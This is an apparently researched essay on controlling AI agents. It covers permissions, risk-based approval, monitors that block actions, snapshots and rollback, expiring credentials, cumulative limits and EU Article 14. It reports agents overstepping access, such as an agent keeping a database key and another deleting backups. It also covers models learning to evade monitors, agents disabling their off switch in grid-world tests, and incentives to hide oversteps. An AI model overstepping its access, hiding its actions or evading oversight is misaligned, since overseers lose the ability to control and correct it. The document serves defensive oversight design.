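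*AI Agents Under EU Law* also recommends giving an agent credentials only for the action it is about to take. It suggests restricting the agent's permissions after it has read untrusted material, such as a web page that might contain hidden instructions.

Permissions are hard to set when nobody knows what a job will involve, as when an engineer asks an agent to find a fault without knowing where it is. An agent can also do harm within its legitimate access, and people sometimes configure the limits wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the tests in which Claude models reached real systems had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which turned out to be faulty.

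Written instructions are therefore still worth having. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). A model falsely told that it has no internet access may conclude that a real website it reaches is part of the simulation. But instructions don't work on every model, as Lim and Neo's test with a locked file showed.

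### Approval according to risk

An agent can ask for approval before doing something outside its standing permissions. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything that crosses a limit set by the user. OpenAI's Operator similarly asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

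The parcel company could sort its agents' actions like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little at stake** | Edit a test copy of the billing code: no approval, but log it | Email a customer about a late parcel: ask the engineer |
| **Much at stake** | Issue a key to the customer database: ask the database's owner | Delete old customer records: ask two people |

The engineer who assigned the invoice job has no authority over the customer database, so could not approve the key. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly distinguishes permission, which determines whether the software lets an action through, from authority, which requires an informed decision by the right person. It also argues that the level of review should depend on the particular case as well as the type of action. For example, a credit decision close to the cut-off deserves more attention than a clear one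 because it is more likely to be wrong. According to the paper, no system for controlling agents adjusted oversight this finely as of April 2026.

Suppose the company's agents take 2,000 actions a day. The time a reviewer needs depends on how many of them require approval:

| Share needing approval | Requests a day | At 20 seconds each | At 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 11 hours 7 minutes | 167 hours |
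| 10% | 200 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 2% | 40 | 13 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Reviewing every action would take one person more than a full working day, even at 20 seconds each. If only 2% of actions needed approval, that person could spend five minutes on each request and finish in a morning.

Sorting will miss some unauthorised actions, but it may still stop more of them overall. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 actions are unauthorised. A tired reviewer who sees all 2,000 and refuses 14% of the unauthorised ones, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop one or two. If sorting sends 8 of the 10 to a reviewer who sees only 40 requests and refuses 60% of the unauthorised ones, as people did in the experiment with 18 actions, that reviewer would stop about five. At these rates, sorting stops more unauthorised actions if it sends more than about 23% of them to the reviewer. The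 two rates come from different people judging different actions, so the example shows only that reviewing fewer requests can be safer.

### Notice and a waiting period

An agent can wait much longer for an answer than its overseer takes to give one. If each answer takes ten minutes to arrive, an agent that stops all work for each of 40 requests will be idle for 6 hours and 40 minutes.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes software that tracks which steps depend on which, so that a held action delays only the work that needs its result. At the parcel company, this could work as follows:

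1. The agent gives notice that it wants to read the customer database for one night to check addresses. The notice goes to the database's owner and the security team.
2. The software holds the address check and the final report, which both need the key. The agent continues correcting the address field and testing it on made-up addresses.
3. The owner agrees, refuses or offers something narrower, such as 100 sample addresses.
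4. Before releasing the held steps, the software checks whether circumstances have changed. If the owner has already confirmed the addresses another way, the agent no longer needs the key.

The company also has to decide whether silence counts as approval, as under the Belgian rule for unauthorised contracts, or as refusal, as under the German one. Treating silence as refusal is safer for changes that are hard to undo or that affect many people. For minor changes, the company could let the agent proceed if nobody objects within an hour.

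Letting an agent continue other work while it waits for approval can itself create pressure to approve. Suppose the agent spends the wait rebuilding the refund checks to use the key. The software allows this because the work doesn't need the key yet, but a refusal would waste all of it. The owner would face a small fait accompli before the agent had received the key. To avoid this, the software should let work continue only if it would still be useful after a refusal.

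### Blocking an action before it runs

Approval rules depend on someone predicting which types of action are risky. An automatic check can also stop an action that looks wrong in context. In August 2026, Anthropic described one for its tests of models' hacking skills. A classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to aggressively probe or escape the test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

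The parcel company's monitoring checked only for failed logins. A better check would compare each action with the agent's task, which was to fix a fault in the billing system. A request for a key to a different system doesn't fit that task, so the check would block it and alert an administrator. The administrator could take a week to decide, because nothing would have changed in the meantime. Anthropic similarly asks outside testers to tell their monitors what each exercise permits.

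False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose 2 of the day's 2,000 actions are unauthorised, and the check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 22 alerts a day, about 20 of them false. If every alert ended a task, the company would lose up to 20 legitimate tasks a day. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about four alerts, nearly half of them real.

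People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If a reviewer ignores an alert about a blocked action, however, the action stays blocked, and a mistake would do harm only if the reviewer released the action.

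Using such checks during training could also teach a model to evade them. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training environments to avoid this.

### Small, mislabelled and urgent actions

All these methods can fail when each action is harmless by itself but their combined effect is not. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, give the example of a traveller who asks for an economy flight the next morning for under $250. One agent chooses an 8 a.m. departure, another finds an economy ticket for $235, and a booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees. Each step passes its own check, but none of the checks compares the final price of $263 with the traveller's limit. Wu, Liu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's authorisation while the agent works, as well as screening requests at the start and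 auditing the results.

A payment card capped at $250 would have prevented this problem, because all the costs were charged in one payment. Other series of actions never combine into one step that a cap could block. If the parcel company's agent may look up any customer, and looks up 500 new ones a day, it will have read 100,000 customers' records after 200 days without making an unusual request. Preventing this requires a limit on the total number of customers whose records it can read.

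Approval rules also fail when somebody wrongly labels an action as easy to undo. PocketOS had a backup of its database, so deleting the database would have looked reversible, but the agent deleted the backup too. A label can also become wrong over time, as it would have for the access key. People writing approval rules should therefore consider how hard an action will be to undo by the time somebody is likely to notice it, which may be weeks later.

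An agent should not label its own actions as reversible or irreversible, since it may misjudge them or benefit from calling them reversible. The people who run the affected system are better placed to do this, and they can test a label by making the change on a copy and trying to undo it. Until they have tested it, treating the action as irreversible is safer. If this raised the share of actions needing approval from 2% to 10%, daily review time would rise from 13 minutes to 67, at 20 seconds per review.

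Some tasks can't wait for a person's approval. A failed invoice run at 2 a.m. can probably wait until morning, but if an intruder is copying customer records, every minute matters. The company could authorise in advance a few emergency actions that protect the system and are easy to undo, such as closing a connection or pausing payments. For anything else, the agent would contact somebody on call.

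The agent shouldn't decide what counts as an emergency, because an agent rewarded for finishing its work would have a reason to treat every deadline as one. In its request, the agent should also tell the person on call what would happen if it did nothing and how soon it needs an answer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists both among the things developers need to document for high-risk agents.

### What Article 14 requires

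According to the European Commission's summary in *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they operate, and the oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it.

Article 14 doesn't generally require approval before an action. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the type of oversight depends on the developer's assessment of the remaining risks. Reviewing an action afterwards is enough if this leaves an acceptable risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the action is irreversible and the remaining risk would be unacceptable, somebody must be able to intervene in time. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd,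 where people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. They were postponed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

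The Act doesn't treat agents as a separate category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing rules for AI systems and models cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking about them as "only preliminary". Whether Article 14 will apply therefore depends on what an agent is for. An agent that sorts job applications would be high-risk, while the parcel company's invoice agent probably wouldn't be.

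General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them. The guidelines aren't binding, but this reading could bring many ordinary office agents under Article 14. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out that the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to classification, so a company could not avoid the high-risk rules by adding an approval step.

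Scholars say Article 14 leaves several questions open. Baum and colleagues argue that the usual models of human oversight assume identifiable moments when a person can intervene, but an agent may take a continuous stream of small actions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators could check that oversight works. A checklist would be cheap but might show only that a stop button exists, while an experiment could show whether people press it in time but would cost much more. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites Fink's warning that the human overseer could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could realistically have prevented.

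Article 14 also leaves a gap for faits accomplis, because it mentions reversing a system's output but not what people have since built on it. Deleting the parcel company's key would reverse the agent's action but not give the refund staff another way to work.

### Widening autonomy on evidence

Baum and colleagues object that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of an agent, and this objection applies to approvals too. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining minor requests.

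Baum and colleagues propose that the head set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance. For example, the agent might decline routine invitations by itself but pass on any message about unpublished research. The head would later inspect what the agent had done and revise the rules. They recognise that such rules could give people an illusion of control, especially if nobody inspects what the agent has done.

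A company can also start with many approvals and remove them as evidence accumulates. Zhu and Cai call this "justified delegation" in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). They would let an agent do more only where there is evidence that its authority is limited, that somebody would detect a failure, and that the system could recover safely. In the research they reviewed, the evidence that agents can take more kinds of action was more convincing than the evidence that people can verify the results or recover from mistakes.

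The amount of evidence needed depends on the harm an action could do. If careful reviewers check 300 address corrections and find nothing unauthorised, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all corrections are unauthorised. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean checks, or 75 days at 40 a day. If the reviewers notice only half of all violations, the company needs twice as many checks. A limit of 1% may be good enough for address corrections, which are easy to undo, but not for keys to the customer database.

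A good record on address corrections is weak evidence of how the agent would handle keys, and a model update may make that record less relevant. An agent might also behave more carefully when it knows that a person has to approve its actions. After removing an approval requirement, the company should therefore keep checking a random sample of actions without letting the agent know which ones. If the sample reveals a violation, the requirement should return automatically, so that nobody has to argue for taking away a freedom that other staff have come to rely on.

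## Reversal, fixed reference points and limits on accumulated change

Permissions and approvals will let some unauthorised changes through, and they are weak against changes that are harmful only in combination. Whether such changes last depends largely on how hard they are to undo. By Maass's inequality, an overseer who can reverse a change easily and reliably has little reason to accept even a small loss.

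### Saving the earlier state

The simplest tool is a snapshot, a saved copy of a system's state that somebody can restore. The system described in *Planarian* (2026) takes one after every tool call. On nine system-administration tasks, this added 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for ordinary full snapshots.

Restoring a snapshot removes all later changes, including other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this on small files edited first by an agent and then by somebody else. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's edit. A merge, which compared the saved copy with the later versions, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, the merge left the conflict unresolved.

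Reversing changes to databases caused a subtler problem. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then exactly matched the snapshot taken before the agent acted, so a check against that snapshot would not have detected the loss.

An undo log records how to reverse each change separately, so an overseer can remove one and keep the rest, but it works only for the kinds of change its designers anticipated. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had a model write changes to an agent's own configuration, along with instructions for undoing them. Of the 478 changes that worked as intended, 197 (41%) had undo instructions that failed testing. Most of these failures came from the limited set of undo commands, which covered settings, prompts, tools and routing. With those commands, even a program that knew the earlier state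 could reverse only 48 of the 197. With added commands for files, network connections and a few other things, it could reverse 191.

Reconstructing a lost state is a poor substitute for saving it. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), researchers hid an agent's old prompt and asked a program to write a replacement that would undo a later change. About one task in six had a different outcome, but the new failures and new successes cancelled out, so the agent's average success rate barely moved. A saved copy of the prompt restored the old behaviour. The test covered only three reconstructed prompts, all similar.

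Agents also can't be relied on to clean up after themselves. Bang, Park and colleagues (*Lost in Recovery*, 2026) put computer-use agents into states where something had gone wrong and found that they had little tendency to return to an earlier state. Success rose more than tenfold when a model was given the explicit job of doing so. They judged success by replaying the remaining steps of a run that had worked, which can reveal a changed hidden file that a screenshot would miss.

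### Changes that lapse unless confirmed

A company can also hold back an agent's changes until somebody has checked them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies file changes to a shadow copy and keeps outgoing messages in an outbox. The system checks the task as a whole before making anything permanent. In one example, an agent reads logs containing a secret access key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues, which are routine steps that together could leak the key.

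Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in a test before they took effect, while adaptations of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed the workflows around the kind of risk that Cordon looks for, so the result is better evidence for the value of checking whole tasks than for how Cordon would perform elsewhere. They also compared ways of recovering from five scripted failures, with 15 trials in total. The agent could always resume its work after a Cordon rollback, but never after an ordinary restore in Git, a standard tool for tracking versions of files, mainly because the restore left new files behind. Deleting those files as well allowed the agent to resume in 12 out of 15 trials.

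Staging is most useful against faits accomplis when unconfirmed changes expire. On some network routers, an engineer can apply a new configuration that the router undoes after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms it. In the original story, the administrator had to act to remove the agent's access key. If the parcel company had treated new keys the way these routers treat new configurations, the agent's key would have disappeared overnight unless the database's owner had acted to keep it.

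### What nobody can take back

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person restoring it must be able to do so alone. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender deletes every copy on the company's server.

Two researchers drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they classed 115 (57%) as irreversible. When one of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 of the others were stricter. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. Both figures can be right, because an agent may have many irreversible tools and seldom use them.

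Rollback systems have the same limit. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's working folder and conversation record, but does not reverse network requests or calls to outside services. Cordon can cancel a message in its outbox but can't recall one it has released. A company can only compensate for these actions, for example with a refund or a correction, so it needs to decide whether to allow them before the agent acts.

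### Undoing changes even when they are useful

Being able to reverse a change doesn't ensure that anyone will. Under a rule of reversal by default, the overseer undoes every unauthorised change, even a useful one, and anyone may then propose it for approval. At the parcel company, the administrator would delete the key and the product team would apply for access to the database. The security team would then decide whether to grant access, as it should have done from the beginning.

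Undoing a useful change also hurts the overseer. Suppose each unauthorised change does a company 2 units of harm in lost control if it stays, and undoing it does 5 units of harm in disrupted work. A manager looking at one such change will always see a good reason to leave it in place. But suppose this leniency leads to 20 such changes a year, for a total of 40 units of harm. If a strict rule of undoing every such change would reduce the number to 4, the total would be only 20 units. The rule is worth having if it brings the number below 8, even though each reversal does 3 more units of harm than leaving the change in place.

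The number might not fall, because undoing a change doesn't by itself give a reward-seeking agent a reason to ask first, and an agent without memory won't know that the rule exists. Any reduction would have to come from people. Developers could include the reversals in training, and engineers could remove the permission that made the change possible. Staff who know that unapproved access will be removed would also stop building refund checks that depend on it, which would make later reversals less disruptive. If the cost of undoing a change fell from 5 to 1, the company would gain from every reversal and wouldn't need to bind itself.

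### What tripwires can and can't do

Deterrence scholars have studied the similar problem of how a defender can convince others that it will respond even when responding will hurt it. One answer is a tripwire, which makes the response automatic or very likely. The usual example is the Western garrison in Cold War Berlin, which was far too small to defend the city. Schelling argued that an attack would kill so many American soldiers that the United States could not let the matter rest.

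Altman considers tripwires "often the best policy tool" against faits accomplis and recommends concentrating on deterrence and reversal. He doesn't expect a clear public warning to be enough. But he cautions that stationing troops can be a provocation, or even a fait accompli itself, and that American tripwires may not be worth their risks and costs.

Maass also wants defenders to prepare early, but in *Salami Tactics* he is less confident in tripwires. A threat to fight a major war over a minor interest is hard to believe, so he recommends making the gain hard to seize and preparing responses whose consequences the defender can bear. These measures include fortifying likely targets, detecting moves quickly, and planning sanctions or a counter-seizure elsewhere. He prefers troops who can help defend a place to troops who only signal that reinforcements will come.

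Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that small forces deter much. Leaders can decline to respond even after soldiers die. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. An attacker may also expect to win quickly and dig in before reinforcements arrive, which makes a later response harder. Reiter and Poast point out that North Korea held back in 1949, when a substantial American force was in the South, and attacked in 1950, when only a small one was there. By then, the communists had also won in China, among other changes.

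They also dispute that the garrison in West Berlin deterred a Soviet invasion. Archives opened since the Cold War suggest that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade, but the garrison may be one reason they didn't. A University of Chicago dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), reaches the opposite conclusion from Reiter and Poast, arguing that nationalism obliges a government to respond once its soldiers are involved.

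Altman's data don't settle the question. Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, notes that most seizures since 1990 targeted places without a garrison. Garrisons may deter attacks, but states also tend to station troops in the places they value most and would fight hardest for. Colas concludes more firmly from the same research that a vigorous military response while a seizure is under way is often enough to make it fail.

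Part of the sceptics' case is easier to answer for AI agents. Every night, a program can compare the company's access keys with an approved list and delete any that aren't on it, so reversal doesn't depend on someone being angry enough to act. Somebody could still switch the program off or add an exemption, and a product team would press for one if a deleted key stopped its refunds. The company could give each exemption an end date and require someone outside that team to approve it.

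The sceptics' argument about changes becoming entrenched applies fully to tripwires. A tripwire that deletes the key after six weeks would stop refunds that afternoon, just as the administrator would have, while one that deletes it the morning after it was created would disrupt almost nothing.

### Limits that move and limits that stay put

Even a company that reviews every change can lose a great deal if it judges each one separately. Suppose an agent makes ten changes of size 4. One company allows any change of up to 5. Another allows a total departure of up to 12 from the original state:

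| Change | Distance from the original state | Limit of 5 per change | Limit of 12 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Second | 8 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Third | 12 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fourth | 16 | Allowed | Stopped |
| Tenth | 40 | Allowed | Never reached |

The first company measures each change from where the last accepted change left off, a weakness that salami tactics exploit. The second company measures every change from a fixed reference point.

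A fixed reference point also makes a limit that is arbitrary in Altman's sense less dangerous. If software strictly enforces the limit of 12, it doesn't matter that 12 is no more natural than 11 or 13, because an agent that goes right up to the limit has still taken only 12.

Measuring from the original state misses changes that cancel out. Suppose an agent gains access to a system, reads its records and gives the access up, then does the same with nine more systems. Its access is never far from where it started, but by the end it has read the records of ten systems. For actions that can't be undone, such as reading data, the company needs a running total that never goes down.

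### Penalties for side effects

Both kinds of limit require some way to measure how large a change is. AI researchers worked on this in the late 2010s for a different reason: they wanted to stop agents from causing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

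*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The function *d* measures how far the resulting state is from a reference state *s*′, and *β* sets how much that distance matters. With a suitable *β*, an agent will take a few extra steps to avoid breaking a vase, but will still break eggs when asked to make an omelette.

One way to define *d* is by how hard it is to get back to the reference state. If the quickest way back takes *N* steps, reachability is *γᴺ*, where *γ* is a number at or just below 1, and the penalty is 1 − *γᴺ*. With *γ* at 0.99, a change that takes 50 steps to undo has a penalty of about 0.39. Any change that nobody can undo has a penalty of 1, so this measure fails to distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred.

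Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages over all the states that the agent might want to reach:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over every state *x* in the set *S*, and *R*(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *s*. Suppose *γ* is 1 and there are ten states, all reachable from the reference state. If pushing a box sideways leaves eight reachable, the penalty is 0.2. If pushing it into a corner leaves three, the penalty is 0.7.

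Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised this in 2019 with a measure called attainable utility. It replaces the list of states with a set of possible goals, and averages how much the agent's ability to achieve each goal has changed:

*d* = (1/|*G*|) Σ |*V*(*s*′; *g*) − *V*(*s*; *g*)|

Here *V*(*s*; *g*) is the most the agent could achieve on goal *g* from state *s*. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Gaining an access key to a new system would therefore count as a side effect even if it damaged nothing.

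The choice of reference state determines what happens to past changes:

| Reference state | Treatment of a past change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Penalised at every step until undone | The agent resists changes by other people |
| What would exist now if the agent had never acted | Penalised at every step until undone | The agent undoes its own useful work |
| What would exist if the agent had skipped only its last action | Penalised once, then treated as normal | Small changes can add up |

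Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two failures in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt when their effects were measured against the starting state, because the sushi could not be restored once eaten. In another, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. With the never-acted reference state, many versions collected the reward and then put the vase back, because it would have broken without the agent, a behaviour the researchers call offsetting. Some versions that penalised only losses of ability also disabled their own off switch.

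Stepwise inaction is the reference state that leaves out only the last action. It avoided offsetting and gave the best overall results in these tests when combined with either of the two broader measures. But it can fail to penalize harm when doing nothing is itself dangerous. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, an agent that spills coffee inside it receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

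Stepwise inaction is also a moving reference point. If ten changes each have a penalty of 4 and a reward of 5, the agent gains 1 from each and makes them all. The formula doesn't penalize the tenth change more than the first, and the agent never has a reason to reverse any of them. With attainable utility, it might even be penalized again for undoing an earlier change, because that also alters its abilities.

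An overseer wants an agent to offset unauthorised changes. Krakovna and colleagues treated offsetting as a fault because their agent's task was to save the vase. Their formula has no term for authorisation, so it can't distinguish a rescued vase from an access key the agent should never have had. A company that keeps records of what it has approved can use a different reference point: the original state plus every change an overseer has expressly approved. That reference point would not change just because an overseer stayed silent or because refunds had been convenient for six weeks.

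The exact version of relative reachability never became practical outside grid worlds because it compares every pair of states and needs a simulator that can predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Recent work on agents that use tools mostly relies on explicit rules and tests instead. Waghmare and Sufi, who cite relative reachability as a forerunner, look up each tool in a list of how reversible its effects are. EvoUndo accepts a change only if its undo instructions work in simulated tests, so a large reward can't outweigh a failure to recover, as it could if the failure only incurred a penalty.

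Waghmare and Sufi also tested a rule that, once an agent has read data in a session, requires approval before the agent contacts any destination that isn't on an approved list. In recorded runs, the rule would have caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify one. Requiring approval for every write would have caught 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the rule produced 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than requiring approval for every write. All 11 additional catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the advantage may be smaller for agents that rarely use the web.

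### Permissions that expire

When an agent keeps a permission after the task it was granted for, that is a small change nobody has reversed. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a coding agent's access to match the part of the job it is doing. In its example, the agent has to pass a new setting from one file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, gains access to the second file when it needs to work on it, and loses that access when that part is finished. If the agent asks for the second file again later, the system refuses.

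The parcel company's agent needed access to the customer database for one night. If its key had expired the next morning, the staff's first customer lookup would have failed, and they would have had to ask the database's owner for access before anything depended on it.

Expiry dates on permissions achieve little if people renew them out of habit. A company with 200 permissions that each last 30 days has to make about seven renewal decisions a day, and whoever makes them will probably start approving everything. If 150 of the permissions were low-risk and lasted 90 days instead, there would be about three decisions a day. Software can also remove unused permissions without asking anybody.

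Withdrawing a permission from one agent may not be enough, because the agent may have passed it to another or started a job that still relies on it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) presents a protocol for certifying that no delegate or unfinished job can still use a withdrawn permission, as long as the system has a record of every delegate and job. Rollback can also restore a withdrawn permission. If a snapshot from March contains a key that the company cancelled in April, restoring the snapshot in May could make the key work again. Companies should keep the current list of permissions outside the snapshots to prevent this.

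When an agent's permission expires, what it did under that permission isn't undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few of the systems it covered could undo the consequences of an error. It found no benchmark that tests whether a system can undo an agent's actions after the permission for them has expired.

### Reviewing everything an agent can do

Periodic reviews can have a moving reference point too. Suppose an agent starts with access to three systems and gains one more each quarter. A reviewer who compares each quarter with the last will see only one new system each time, but after three years the agent will have access to 15. It would be better for the reviewer to look at the whole list and ask whether the company would give all of that access to a new agent today.

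Huang describes a framework proposed by Engin and Hand that continuously tracks an agent's decision authority, the autonomy of its process and who is accountable for it. The framework checks whether the agent's accumulated authority is drifting towards a dangerous threshold.

It is hard to put a number on something like decision authority. A company could start by counting things such as the systems an agent can write to, the customers whose records it has read, and the money it can spend without approval. These counts would miss some kinds of influence. For example, an agent that writes every summary a manager reads may shape the manager's decisions without any formal authority over them.

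### Splitting, outdated records and honest mistakes

An agent, or the people running it, could get around a cumulative limit by dividing the work among several agents. If four agents each have a limit of 12 and each makes changes totalling 10, no agent breaks its limit but the total is 40. Replacing an agent with a new version could also reset the count. The remedy is to attach the limit to whatever it protects. A monthly cap on how many customers' records AI agents may read would then cover all the agents together, including copies and successors. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) deals with the related problem of dividing authority among an agent's predecessors, successors and copies so that the total doesn't grow. However, one busy agent can use up a shared limit and delay the others.

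Original states also go out of date. After two years, the parcel company may have closed some systems and deliberately given its agents access to others, and an agent that tried to restore the original arrangement would behave like the one that took the sushi. Adding approved changes to the reference point solves this but creates a risk of gradual drift. If the company approves a change of 4 every quarter, its reference point will have moved by 40 after ten quarters, with an overseer's consent at each step. If the company also keeps the original on file, a reviewer can measure how far the agent has gone beyond what anyone approved and how far the approved changes have moved the reference point from the original.

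The overseer can undo a change without first working out why the agent made it. Reversing an honest mistake as strictly as a deliberate grab may seem unfair, particularly when error explains so many of the known incidents, but deleting a key doesn't punish the agent. It disrupts the work of people who had come to rely on the key, and a transition period of a few days, set in advance, can reduce that disruption.

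Penalties in training are different, because an agent that expects the same penalty whether it reports an overstep or hides it has little reason to report it. Suppose again that an agent earns 1 for completing an action its overseer would refuse. If it hides the action, the overseer discovers and undoes it half the time, and the agent then loses the 1 and receives a penalty of 3. Hiding is therefore worth 1 − 0.5 × (1 + 3) = −1 on average, while asking and being refused is worth 0. If a reported action is also undone but the penalty is between 0 and 1, say 0.5, then acting and reporting is worth −0.5, which is worse than asking but better than hiding. An agent that discovers a mistake too late to ask still does best by reporting it.

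This works only if overseers find enough of what agents hide. If overseers found one hidden overstep in ten, hiding would be worth 0.6, and reporting would not be the better choice however small the penalty on reported oversteps.

An automatic rule will sometimes delete a key that somebody properly approved but forgot to record. The company should therefore disable keys before deleting them, so that it can restore a wrongly disabled key in seconds.
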